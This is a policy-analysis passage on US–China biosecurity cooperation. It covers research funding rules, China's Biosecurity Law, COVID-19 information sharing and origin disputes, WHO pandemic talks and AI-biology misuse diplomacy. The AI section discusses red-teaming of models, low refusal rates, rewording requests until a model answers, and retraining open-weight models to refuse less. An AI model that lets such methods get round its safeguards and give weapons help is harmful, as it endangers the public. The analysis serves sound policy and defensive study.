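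Universities that receive federal money must also report privately funded work of this kind, but the policy doesn't prohibit it. The policy only encourages laboratories with no federal funding to follow the same procedures. According to a footnote, stopping all such research would take new legislation.

The policy's full text bans federal funding for any life sciences research conducted in a "country of concern", and for research outside the United States by people or institutions of concern. The ban applies regardless of the experiment's risk. NIH already treats China as a country of concern, so a federally funded bird flu study in Shanghai would almost certainly be ineligible, even if it only counted infected ducks. A Chinese scientist working in an American laboratory would not fall under this ban.

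### China's Biosecurity Law

China adopted its Biosecurity Law in 2020, and it took effect in April 2021. The law grew out of the 2003 SARS epidemic, which exposed weaknesses in disease surveillance and laboratory procedures, according to the Asia Centre for Health Security. In 2014 China's leaders made biosecurity part of national security. Officials had begun drafting the law before COVID-19, and the pandemic hastened its adoption.

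The law covers infectious disease, laboratories, biotechnology, bioterrorism and invasive species. It makes organisations that conduct biotechnology research responsible for identifying and managing the risks, whoever pays for the work. It also classifies this research as high, medium or low risk according to the harm it could do, and requires government approval or registration for high- and medium-risk work. Separate regulations divide pathogens into four classes by how infectious and harmful they are, and set different requirements for transporting, storing and using each class. China therefore combines a list of pathogens with a judgement about the possible consequences of the research, as the United States now does.

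Article 74 sets fines of 1 million to 10 million yuan for prohibited biotechnology research, or more if the offender made a large profit. It also bans the people responsible from such work for between ten years and life.

| | US research policy (2026) | China's Biosecurity Law (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Recipients of federal life sciences money | All organisations doing biotechnology research in China |
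| What officials look at | Seven outcomes and the possible harm to society | Three levels of research risk, plus four classes of pathogen |
| Who decides | Funding agencies, advised by universities and a national board | Government departments for health, science and agriculture |
| After a breach | Loss of funding, with up to five years' exclusion | Fines, confiscation and bans of ten years to life |

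China's system looks stricter on paper because it is set in law and covers private research. But several ministries share the work, and the Asia Centre for Health Security finds gaps where their responsibilities meet. It also says that practical capacity hasn't fully caught up with policy. The American policy covers fewer laboratories, but its requirements are more precise. No good public measure of compliance exists for either, and American agencies are still implementing their policy.

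Newer Chinese rules have focused on patients. A regulation in force since 1 May 2026 sets requirements for clinical studies of gene editing, stem cells and similar treatments, according to Zhong Lun's *Regulatory Compliance*. The regulation gives China more control over biotechnology but has little to do with dangerous pathogens.

### Why the rules have become more alike

Unofficial dialogue cannot have started the American move to mandatory screening. NTI and CACDA called for it in February 2026, but the US government had made screening a funding condition almost two years earlier, and Trump had ordered its replacement in May 2025. The dialogue is more likely to influence China, which has not yet made a rule.

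Domestic politics explains much more of what the United States did. Hopkins attributes the momentum behind screening to security concerns in both parties, industry support and a series of biosecurity incidents. A June 2026 open letter, published by GEN as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, brought together life scientists, technologists and former White House officials. ChinaTalk lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its supporters. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* makes a commercial case, arguing that mandatory screening would give an advantage to companies that meet US security standards.

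Conservatives also pressed for limits on pathogen research. In April 2026, the Heritage Foundation's *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* criticized the White House for missing its deadline for a strategy on research that receives no federal funding, and urged Congress to put the president's policies into law.

Both governments tightened their rules in response to epidemics but drew different lessons from them. After SARS and COVID-19, China concentrated on surveillance, laboratory safety and coordination between ministries. Trump blamed COVID-19 on reckless experiments abroad, and his administration restricted both risky research and American funding for work in China. The pandemic therefore led to more similar laboratory rules in the two countries but fewer chances for their scientists to work together.

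Chinese specialists have also learned from American practice without any agreement between the governments. Wang, Sun and Zhang trace the idea of screening to a US advisory board's 2006 report, which warned that lists of pathogens could not keep up with synthetic DNA, and they make the same argument for a Chinese system. Their article is good evidence that the idea has spread among experts, but the Chinese government has not adopted it.

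ChinaTalk suggests that, if China introduces mandatory screening, the two governments exchange yearly figures on how many orders their suppliers screen, how much of the market that covers and how many orders need human review. Companies may resist releasing this data. Sharing details of suspicious orders would be even harder, so ChinaTalk would let each government deal with its own flagged customers privately at first. American suppliers might then never learn that a supplier in Shenzhen had refused a dangerous customer.

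## Disease outbreaks and the World Health Organization

DNA screening can protect both countries even if their governments never speak to each other, but outbreak warnings depend on fast communication. If infections double every six days, for example, a three-week delay means that about 11 times as many people have caught the disease by the time the warning arrives. But an official who sends a warning early, before the facts are certain, risks a false alarm, lost trade and angry superiors.

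COVID-19 tested the channels between the United States and China more severely than any other outbreak. In January 2020, much of the most useful information came from scientists and public websites, while officials were late to confirm important facts. Official health contacts are probably weaker now than they were then.

### Health cooperation before 2020

China hid the extent of the SARS epidemic for months in 2003. China and the United States then worked together more closely, especially after outbreaks of H5N1 bird flu in 2004 and 2005. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) helped China CDC change from a research institute into an agency that could respond to outbreaks. The two agencies also set up one of the world's largest flu surveillance networks, according to political scientist Deborah Seligsohn's *Broken China-US relations put the world's health at risk* (Eco-Business).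 *A Look Back at U.S.-China Cooperation on HIV* (Initiative for U.S.-China Dialogue on Global Issues, 2024) describes how a joint HIV programme that began in 2002 developed laboratories and treatment guidelines, and how that collaboration has since weakened.

The American staff in Beijing were probably the most useful part of this cooperation for early warning. One of them, the epidemiologist Linda Quick, worked inside China CDC and advised a programme that trained Chinese specialists to investigate outbreaks. Someone in that position might hear about an unusual cluster of pneumonia before anyone had written a report on it.

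Most of these posts were gone by the time COVID-19 appeared. The US CDC had about 47 people in China in January 2017 and about 14 by early 2020, according to Reuters reporting in The Business Standard's *US slashed CDC staff inside China prior to coronavirus outbreak*. PolitiFact found that American staff fell from eight to three and Chinese staff from 39 to 11. The number of Americans working specifically on new disease threats fell from four to zero. Quick left in July 2019 after learning that the government would end the post in September, according to Dawn's *Trump administration axed CDC expert job in China months before coronavirus outbreak*. The US National Science Foundation and the US Agency for International Development had also closed their Beijing offices, according to a Reuters report relayed by PoliticusUSA (2020).

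The US CDC replied that losing the adviser had not made it harder for Washington to get information, according to Taipei Times (2020). It had learned of the Wuhan cases on 31 December 2019, but the city announced them publicly that day. An adviser inside China CDC would have been most useful in the days before the announcement and in the following three weeks, when the main question was whether the virus spread between people. Nobody can know whether Chinese colleagues would have told Quick anything, particularly once they had orders to keep quiet.

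### The first weeks of COVID-19

According to the *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*, US intelligence agencies think the virus first infected someone no later than November 2019. Doctors in Wuhan noticed a cluster of cases in December.

| Date | What happened | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2019 | The Wuhan doctor Li Wenliang warned former classmates of a SARS-like illness. ProMED, an alert service run by disease specialists, circulated reports of unexplained pneumonia | Private chat and email |
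| 31 December | Wuhan's health commission announced 27 cases | Public notice |
| 3 January 2020 | China gave the World Health Organization (WHO) details of 44 cases. The heads of the US and Chinese CDCs were in contact | Official |
| 11 January | Scientists published the viral genome | Research website |
| 12 January | China formally shared the genome | Official |
| 20 January | The head of a Chinese government expert group confirmed spread between people | State television |
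| 16 February | A joint WHO–China mission began, with two US government scientists | Official |

The virus's genome was the most valuable thing China shared. Zhang Yongzhen's team at Fudan University in Shanghai had sequenced it by 5 January, and Edward Holmes, a collaborator at the University of Sydney, posted it online on 11 January with Zhang's agreement. Laboratories abroad could then design tests and vaccines without a sample of the virus. The American company Moderna and US government scientists had chosen their vaccine's design by 13 January.

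Zhang released the genome even though China's National Health Commission had told laboratories on 3 January not to publish anything about the virus without approval, and to destroy their samples or hand them to designated institutions. A Chinese official later said the order about samples was for biosafety. The day after the genome appeared, the authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification". The world got the sequence on 11 January because two scientists knew and trusted each other. The Pentagon has since put Fudan on a list of institutions that its researchers should avoid.

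The United States had missed an earlier chance to see the genome. On 28 December, two weeks before Holmes posted Zhang's sequence, Ren Lili, a virologist in Beijing, submitted a nearly complete one to GenBank, a public database run by NIH. The database's staff checked submissions for technical quality, not importance to public health, and apparently nobody there realised what it was. They asked for missing details, received no answer and removed the submission from their queue on 16 January. Congress learned of this only years later.

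Official channels worked less well. On 6 January the US CDC offered to send a team to China, but American government experts did not join an investigation there until the WHO mission six weeks later. In February the Trump administration publicly criticised China for censoring information and keeping US experts out, according to The Daily Herald's *US scrapped CDC expert job in China months before outbreak*.

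The most damaging delay was in telling the public that the virus could spread between people. On 14 January WHO relayed a preliminary Chinese finding that there was no clear evidence of such spread. The same day, the head of China's National Health Commission privately told provincial officials that clusters of cases suggested it was possible, according to internal documents later obtained by the Associated Press. The public heard six days later, after the Lunar New Year travel season had begun.

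Some of this delay came from uncertainty, since many early patients had links to one market and doctors had few tests. Local officials also had reasons to hide bad news from the central government. A hotline between Washington and Beijing could have passed on only what the central government already knew and was willing to share.

The receiving country also has to act on a warning. By late January the United States had the genome and knew that the virus was spreading between people, but a faulty US CDC test then delayed American testing for weeks. Seligsohn reports that American doctors kept consulting colleagues in Wuhan about treatment, even at the height of the pandemic.

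### Where the virus came from

Scientists could use the genome without knowing how the first person caught the virus. Cooperation failed almost completely on the question of the virus's origin, which raised the possibility of blame.

In 2021 WHO set up an independent group of 27 experts, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO). Its findings appear in WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025). The group considered four explanations:

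- **An animal infected a person.** Most of the published evidence supports this. The Huanan market in Wuhan helped the virus spread, but the first infection may have happened elsewhere. The closest known bat viruses are too different to be the direct source, and nobody has fully traced the market's wild animals back through the trade.
- **A laboratory or fieldwork accident.** The group could neither rule this out nor confirm it, because China had not provided staff health records or safety documents from Wuhan's laboratories.
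- **Imported frozen food.** The group found no new evidence for this theory, which Chinese officials had promoted.
- **Deliberate alteration of the virus, followed by an accident.** The group found no scientific evidence favouring this over natural mutation.

WHO had also asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients and more detail about the animals on sale in Wuhan, but China has not shared this information, according to WHO (2025). WHO also did not receive some of the information it requested from the United States and Germany, including data behind their governments' own reports on the virus's origin.

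The dispute also divided SAGO's members. The Chinese, Russian and Cambodian members asked not to be listed as authors of its report, and a fourth member resigned two weeks before publication. Twenty-three of the original members repeated in *Nature* in February 2026 that most peer-reviewed evidence points to an animal origin (excerpted in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*).

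American intelligence agencies are split on the origin of COVID-19. A January 2025 memo shows that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had joined the FBI and the Energy Department in thinking a research-related incident more likely, while four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council still favoured a natural origin, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*. Hart's *The Lab-Leak Memos* reports that the CIA and the Energy Department have low confidence in their view and the FBI has moderate confidence. News reports at the time said the CIA's shift was not based on new intelligence, so it adds little to the scientific evidence.

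In June 2026 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released more records and alleged that they showed links between US-funded research, the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the former US health official Anthony Fauci. Fauci has repeatedly denied misleading Congress or covering up the virus's origin. US intelligence agencies still have no definitive conclusion about that origin, according to *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress* (Çebi Demir, 2026).

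Hart, who favours the laboratory explanation, quotes a 2023 memo on what would help to establish the virus's origin. Evidence that a Chinese laboratory held the virus or a close relative would strongly support a laboratory origin, while an infected animal population in the market's supply chain would be evidence against it. China is best placed to look for both kinds of evidence.

Beijing says the question is largely settled. After the CIA announced its view, the Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called a laboratory origin "extremely unlikely", citing visits to Wuhan laboratories by WHO and Chinese experts, according to Al Jazeera's *CIA says 'more likely' COVID-19 originated from a lab*. In July 2021, a few months after those visits, WHO proposed a second phase that included audits of Wuhan laboratories. Zeng Yixin, a deputy head of the National Health Commission, publicly rejected the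 plan. In an April 2025 paper, the Chinese government suggested that investigators look for the virus's origin in the United States.

China's refusal to share records is better evidence of how it would behave after the next outbreak than of how this one began. A government might withhold records whether the virus came from a laboratory or from a badly regulated animal trade, since both would be embarrassing. Many Americans nonetheless take the refusal as a sign of guilt.

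The dispute has also made future sharing harder. American politicians have cited the Wuhan laboratory as a reason to restrict research with China, which sets a discouraging precedent for any Chinese scientist seeking permission to disclose an accident. In June 2026, participants in the unofficial US–China health care dialogue agreed that transparency can build trust but also become a vulnerability when biomedical science is politicised, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations.

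### Official health talks since the pandemic

Cao Xuetao, a deputy head of China's National Health Commission, held talks in Washington in September 2024. This was the first ministerial-level visit to the United States by China's health authorities since 2017, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. health departments agree to strengthen institutional dialogue* (2024). Some accounts make the broader claim that the two countries held no high-level public health meeting between 2017 and 2024. The available evidence does not establish this, since US officials may have visited China, or the two sides may have spoken by telephone or met in other countries.

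Presidents Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, but CSIS's *The Health Security Outcomes of APEC and the Biden-Xi Dialogue* concluded that their talks led to few meaningful new commitments on health security.

At the 2024 talks, officials agreed to improve communication and cooperation between their technical agencies. According to China CDC's *Director General Shen Hongbing Meets with Director of U.S. CDC China Program* (2024), the head of China CDC met the outgoing director of the US CDC's China programme the next month and welcomed a new deputy director. The programme had therefore survived the cuts and the pandemic.

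This recovery doesn't seem to have lasted. The participants in the June 2026 health care dialogue reported that collaboration between the governments had eroded while business deals kept growing. They also said that drug regulators' inspections of sites in the other country had not fully returned to pre-pandemic levels.

The most visible recent exchanges involve hospitals and private foundations. In September 2026 Peking Union Medical College Hospital and the China Medical Board, an American foundation, renewed a medical training agreement for five years. The US ambassador, David Perdue, praised the hospital as an example of what the two countries can do together. Zeng, who had rejected the laboratory audits in 2021, called for joint efforts to safeguard global health security, according to Xinhua's *Chinese hospital, U.S. foundation carry forward century-old ties* (2026). Such exchanges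 keep doctors in contact, but the agreement does not cover outbreak reporting.

### The American withdrawal from WHO

President Trump first moved to leave WHO in July 2020, accusing it of being too close to China. Biden cancelled the withdrawal, and Trump restarted it when he returned to office in January 2025. In his order, Trump blamed WHO for mishandling the pandemic and complained that China paid it far less than the United States did. The United States says its withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, according to Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026).

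The criticism of WHO has some basis. In January 2020 its leaders publicly praised China's openness while some of its staff privately complained about missing data. But WHO has no power to enter a country or force a government to disclose anything. The International Health Regulations require governments to assess a possible international emergency within 48 hours and then report it to WHO within 24 hours, but governments face no penalty if they don't.

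Leaving WHO doesn't give the United States a better source of information about China. The United States has made separate health agreements with several African countries. A direct agreement with China might be quicker in an emergency than going through WHO, but the two governments would have to negotiate one first. The United States also rejected the amendments to the International Health Regulations that WHO members adopted in 2024. China remains a WHO member and in May 2025 pledged $500 million to it over five years.

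### The Pandemic Agreement and its unfinished annex

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding and meant to make the world safer and fairer in future pandemics. China supported the agreement. Trump's order to withdraw from WHO had already taken the United States out of the negotiations.

No country can sign the WHO Pandemic Agreement yet, because members postponed the hardest part, an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS). The annex addresses a grievance that led Indonesia to stop sending bird flu samples to WHO's laboratories in 2007. Foreign companies were using such samples to develop vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. Under PABS, a country that finds a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic sequences. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20 per cent of their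 vaccines, drugs and tests available to WHO as they produced them. They would donate at least half of that share and sell the rest at affordable prices.

Negotiators disagree about how to enforce the exchange. Developing countries want binding contracts with drug companies, according to Cullinan's (2026) report from the September round, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*. Developed countries have argued for anonymous access to genetic sequences (Hindustan Times, *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*). Anonymous access is fast, and in January 2020 anyone could download Zhang's coronavirus genome without signing anything. But if nobody knows which companies used a sequence, WHO can't ask them for vaccines in return.

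Some basic definitions are also unsettled. In September, delegates were still discussing which pathogens the annex should cover and whether to exclude influenza viruses, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). WHO already has a separate sharing arrangement for pandemic influenza.

The negotiators missed their original deadline of May 2026, and members gave them another year. The latest round ended on 13 November without a final text. Delegates reported significant progress on access and benefits and planned three more rounds between January and March, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). Member states again promised to finish by May 2027, as WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) announced. Even then, the agreement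 will not take effect until 30 days after 60 countries ratify it, according to Xinhua's *WHO chief calls for deal on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing system* (2026).

China does not appear to have set out a detailed public position on the annex, and it has interests on both sides. New viruses have emerged in China, so it could be among the countries that share samples and expect something in return. But it also has a large vaccine industry, whose companies might have to give up part of their production.

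A finished annex would give governments a better reason to share pathogen genomes, the information China shared most successfully in 2020. It is not designed to make governments open laboratory records, and it would bind the United States only if it joined.

### How a warning would travel today

If doctors in a Chinese city noticed a cluster of severe pneumonia and officials followed the rules, the hospital would tell the health authorities and the Chinese government would notify WHO. The United States is no longer a member of WHO, and because it rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations, the two countries now work under different versions of the reporting rules. The United States might have to rely on what WHO published or what a friendly government passed on.

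Beijing could also contact Washington directly. China CDC could call its American counterpart, as in January 2020, or speak to the US CDC's staff in China. Seligsohn wrote in 2022 that the US Embassy also had a health attaché. Trump and Xi have met three times this year, so Xi's office could message Trump's, but probably only after Chinese officials had decided how serious the outbreak was. The two governments have agreed to create a channel for AI incidents but have announced nothing similar for disease.

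The first hint of a new outbreak would therefore probably come from a doctor's message, a local news report or a genetic sequence, much as it did in 2019. ProMED and similar services don't need either government's permission to pass on such reports. But scientists now have fewer joint projects and more reason to be careful about informal contact, and Chinese researchers know that the authorities closed Zhang's laboratory after it released the SARS-CoV-2 genome in January 2020.

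These informal routes would be much less effective after a laboratory accident. Doctors might notice the patients and scientists might publish the genome, but only a few people would know that a worker had fallen ill or a filter had failed, and their government would have to decide whether to tell anyone.

China would have similar trouble learning about an outbreak that began in the United States. In 2024, while American officials were still working within WHO, bird flu spread among American dairy cattle, and scientists criticised the US Department of Agriculture for posting viral sequences without saying exactly when or where it had collected the samples.

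## Talks on AI and biological misuse

In September 2026 President Trump and President Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, something their governments don't have for disease outbreaks. An AI model that helps a biologist design a vaccine may also help someone cause an epidemic. Experts from both countries have asked their governments to work on this danger together. AI came up at all three Trump–Xi summits between May and November, but neither government appears to have mentioned biology in what it published about AI after the last two.

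### How AI could help a malicious user

A biologist can ask a language model to explain a paper, find the mistake in a failed experiment or write software to compare viral genomes. More specialised programs, called biological design tools, propose new proteins or predict what a change to a gene will do. These abilities are useful in medicine, but some could also help a person planning an attack.

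In *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, an essay that builds on the March 2026 workshop at Livermore, Goldsmith writes that language models might give dangerous information to people who couldn't have found or understood it alone. Design tools might help a group identify and produce a more harmful agent, though Goldsmith writes that they apparently cannot yet create or modify pathogens dangerous on a large scale.

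An attacker with the right information would still have to obtain materials, get past a DNA supplier's checks and do difficult laboratory work. This is why the Livermore panels could disagree about AI. A good answer from a model might save a trained virologist weeks but still leave a beginner unable to grow anything. The most useful evidence would compare what people can do in a laboratory with and without a model's help.

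### Evidence from 2026

The best-known evidence from 2026 consists of requests to AI models, not laboratory results. The misuse cases that Anthropic published in September show that some people asked AI models worrying questions, but they can't show whether any of those people meant harm or would have succeeded. Anthropic also sees only its own users, so it won't know if someone it blocks tries another company's model.

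The other finding is that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, refused requests to make biological weapons less reliably than American models did. It comes from a risk evaluation cited in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). Evaluators typically test this by sending a model requests it should refuse and counting how often it refuses.

Small differences in refusal rates can matter a lot when a user keeps trying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests and another refuses 80 per cent. If each attempt is independent, someone who tries ten wordings of a request has about a 10 per cent chance of getting at least one answer from the first model and an 89 per cent chance from the second.

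A refusal test doesn't measure whether a model's answers would help someone cause harm. A model that answers every question but gets the biology wrong may be less dangerous than a more capable one that occasionally fails to refuse. MacCarthy and Schonander conclude that China's open models are riskier than American ones, but they cite only one evaluation, of a single model, which is weak evidence for a claim about a whole country's developers.

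### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

When a company keeps a model on its own computers, users must send their questions to the company, so it can look for suspicious patterns, close an account or quickly add a safeguard for everyone. Anthropic could find its September cases only because it runs its models this way.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The developer can't see what people ask the copies on their own machines, and users can retrain a model so that it refuses less. A developer who discovers a dangerous ability after release can publish a safer version but can't take back the copies people already have. Careful testing therefore matters most before release.

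Goldsmith argues that this gives the United States and China a common interest, because a terrorist could use an open model from either country against both. The essay recommends that Washington build an intelligence effort to watch public forums and the dark web for people working together on harmful models, and be willing to exchange findings with China. This monitoring might catch a group that recruits or shares files online, but it would probably miss someone who downloads a model once and uses it offline. Goldsmith accepts that nobody can search the whole internet.

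### From Geneva to Beijing

MacCarthy and Schonander say the first official US–China talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, focused on military uses. Biden and Xi reached an understanding that year on human control of nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation followed, according to an AFP report in The Standard. The governments had still not resumed the Geneva talks when MacCarthy and Schonander wrote in May 2026.

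Cybersecurity concerns revived the subject after Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release to keep hackers from exploiting it. MacCarthy and Schonander saw this as the moment for talks on preventing AI from helping people with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Before the Beijing summit, analysts told AFP that Trump and Xi shared worries about autonomous weapons, hacking and new bioweapons designed with AI.

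At that summit, in mid-May, the two leaders agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed this the following week. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had already told CNBC that the countries would set up a "protocol", particularly "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". His remark was the closest either government came in 2026 to describing the danger that worries biosecurity specialists, but he didn't mention biology, and "non-state actors" also includes hackers.

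Bessent also said he did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead in AI, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. The plan was to write American practices and values into the rules and then spread them to the world. A Chinese official could reasonably take this as an invitation to accept American rules.

Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' official accounts of the Beijing summit and found that Washington presented a set of practical deals while Beijing presented a doctrine for the relationship. This ambiguity, which Liu calls "mutually useful", let both leaders claim success, but an AI dialogue eventually has to settle what each side should do.

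### The September dialogue and the incident channel

The first session took place in New York on 20 September, during trade talks. Bessent led the American side with the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. The official Chinese report, carried in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), is mostly about the economy and has one sentence on AI at the end. China's commerce ministry called the session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Some news reports shortened this to the first AI dialogue between the two countries, but they had already held one in Geneva.

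Bessent said that the United States had proposed a way for it and China to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Earlier that month, he had also warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

Trump's public statements were harder to reconcile with the offer. Two days after the New York session, he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI. On 24 September, hours before meeting Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. But according to China's account of the meeting, quoted in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Trump wanted the two countries to "maintain dialogue and strengthen cooperation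 on AI". In the same account, Xi proposed that they jointly prevent "the misuse and abuse of AI".

Both governments announced the incident channel when the summit ended. The White House fact sheet, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), has three sentences on AI. They state that the countries had established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, and would hold the next exchange by November. The countries had also agreed to create a channel for incidents. China's one-page statement matched the American one on the channel and the November dialogue, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

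Neither government has published a definition of an incident. Suppose an American AI company blocks a user who has repeatedly asked how to make a virus more harmful, and finds signs that the user lives in a third country and also uses Chinese models. A useful warning would have to pass from the company to US officials, then to Chinese officials, and from them to Chinese AI developers and DNA suppliers. At each step, someone could decide that the case was too uncertain, too private or too revealing of how the company monitors its users to share. The warning would also need enough detail to identify the person, because the Chinese side could not act on a general report that somebody is asking about viruses.

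An incident channel would be more valuable in biology if it covered such attempts as well as completed attacks. After an attempt, there is still time to stop the person responsible, and either government can report it without admitting a failure. But a government whose own laboratory or AI developer had caused the problem would have the same reasons to stay quiet as after an outbreak.

### Shenzhen

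Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations on 10 November that the two sides expected to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. They had also agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging test methods could directly affect biological risk, since developers would have to check what a malicious user could learn from a model before publishing its weights.

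On the same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio was much more cautious. He said officials had spoken at a technical level and each side had heard the other's view, but there was nothing to announce and the talks were "still a work in progress", according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*. The channel was not yet running in mid-November.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. There appears to be no public report of a separate session of the AI dialogue that month, so the summit may have been the promised exchange. The Korea Times had interpreted the September announcement that way in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). If so, the discussion was left to two presidents who also had trade, Taiwan and a meeting with President Putin on their schedule, instead of being held in a session for specialists.

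The next day Trump announced that the two countries would create "joint guardrails" for AI, because it "may be too super". This was a change, since he had argued that regulation would help China take the lead. He gave no details of what the guardrails would be, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

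Bessent was more specific about military AI, though not entirely consistent. In one interview, he said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any" military decision made with AI, and also that no "major" military operation should begin without a human, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Only the first version would clearly cover a drone choosing a single target. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that limits on military AI need clear definitions and that specialists still lack concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or worsen a war. The same applies to biology. Officials would need to work through cases like the blocked user before they could agree on what to report.

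### What each government has said

| Summit | American account of AI | Chinese account of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A protocol to keep models from non-state actors (Bessent) | An intergovernmental dialogue, and AI that serves human progress |
| Washington, September | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and an incident channel | The same dialogue and channel, plus joint prevention of misuse, with AI under human control |
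| Shenzhen, November | "Joint guardrails" (Trump) and humans in military decisions (Bessent) | Communication and coordination against AI safety risks, with AI under human control |

The Chinese accounts are more consistent because Beijing repeats the same broad principle about human control. American officials mention more practical measures, but usually in interviews and press conferences, which are easier to disown than a written text. When CNA published *Warm embrace, fragile truce* at the end of the Shenzhen summit, the White House had not released an account of the meeting, and it is unclear whether it did so later.

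None of this covers biology. The White House's September fact sheet covers fentanyl, coal, Iran's nuclear programme and two giant pandas, but not biological weapons or pandemics. The passages on AI that Stan quotes from China's September account refer only to misuse in general. Xinhua's Chinese-language report on Shenzhen doesn't mention biology either. It lists drugs, illegal migration, telecoms fraud and AI safety as subjects for cooperation, and quotes Trump as wanting to work together on AI, farm goods and energy.

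Officials may still have discussed biology in private, since a short summary leaves out a lot and "misuse" could easily include a terrorist asking about pathogens. But the choice of negotiators suggests that biology has not been a priority. A finance minister, a trade representative and a vice-premier in charge of the economy can discuss an incident channel, but they would need help from health, science and security officials to decide which biological questions a model should refuse.

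### What experts had already worked out

Unofficial talks on AI began before the official ones. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought experts together since 2019 to discuss AI and national security. MacCarthy and Schonander credit such meetings with helping to prepare for the Geneva talks. The Brookings work also led to a 2026 report on a common understanding of AI risks from non-state actors.

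That report came out before Treasury Secretary Bessent spoke in May of keeping models away from non-state actors. The timing is consistent with the experts having influenced the officials, but Bessent could have arrived at the phrase on his own out of concern about hackers. The experts' choice of subject seems sensible because it let both sides discuss dangerous uses of AI without asking what their own armies were doing with it. NTI and CACDA took the same approach in their joint statement on biosecurity.

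The INHR/CNAS recommendations on AI and biology also came from unofficial talks, and both Chinese and American centres endorsed them. They call for national contact points for AI-related risks. The September channel could serve the same purpose, although neither government has said the idea came from the recommendations.

Other proposals cover what officials would do once talks began. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, suggests non-binding safety guidelines and an exchange of limited information about misuse and incidents. MacCarthy and Schonander want government technical experts to compare methods of red teaming, in which testers pose as attackers and try to get harmful help from a model. They point out that American and Soviet specialists worked together during the Cold War on ways to verify arms control.

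Red-team tests for biology are hard to share safely. A good test contains dangerous questions and a way to tell which answers are correct, so sharing all of it would also reveal which knowledge matters for misuse. The two sides could more safely compare how they choose testers, how many attempts they make and what refusal rate they require before releasing a model. Each could then write its own questions. They might still disagree about results, but they would know whether they were testing for the same thing.

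Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a different starting point to the UN Security Council on 23 September. Governments would begin with small agreements that everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to verify each other's commitments and finally build a global alert system. The BWC already imposes most of that ban on states. An AI agreement would add something if it spelled out what developers must test, refuse and report. Verification would then be the difficult part, as it has been for the BWC.

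### Chinese rules on AI

China has regulated generative AI since 2023 and has more recently updated its rules to cover OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and chatbots that imitate people. MacCarthy and Schonander also cite Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who thinks China is taking AI risks more seriously. His evidence is new guidance from an important technical committee, which publicly and realistically assessed the weaknesses of Chinese models.

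These steps show that China will sometimes restrain its own AI companies, contrary to a common American assumption. They are weaker evidence about biological risk, because they concern human-like chatbots, agents and general weaknesses. Goldsmith thinks many AI laboratories outside the United States have not committed to the standards on biological risk that OpenAI and Anthropic describe, and the Kimi K2.5 result fits that view. A Chinese rule requiring developers to test for biological misuse before publishing a model's weights would be a much better sign than another statement about human control.

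Beijing could adopt such a rule without waiting for Washington, as it could with DNA screening, because a terrorist using a Chinese model might attack China. But an AI developer gives up more by holding back a popular model than a DNA company does by checking its customers.

### Chips, copying and open models

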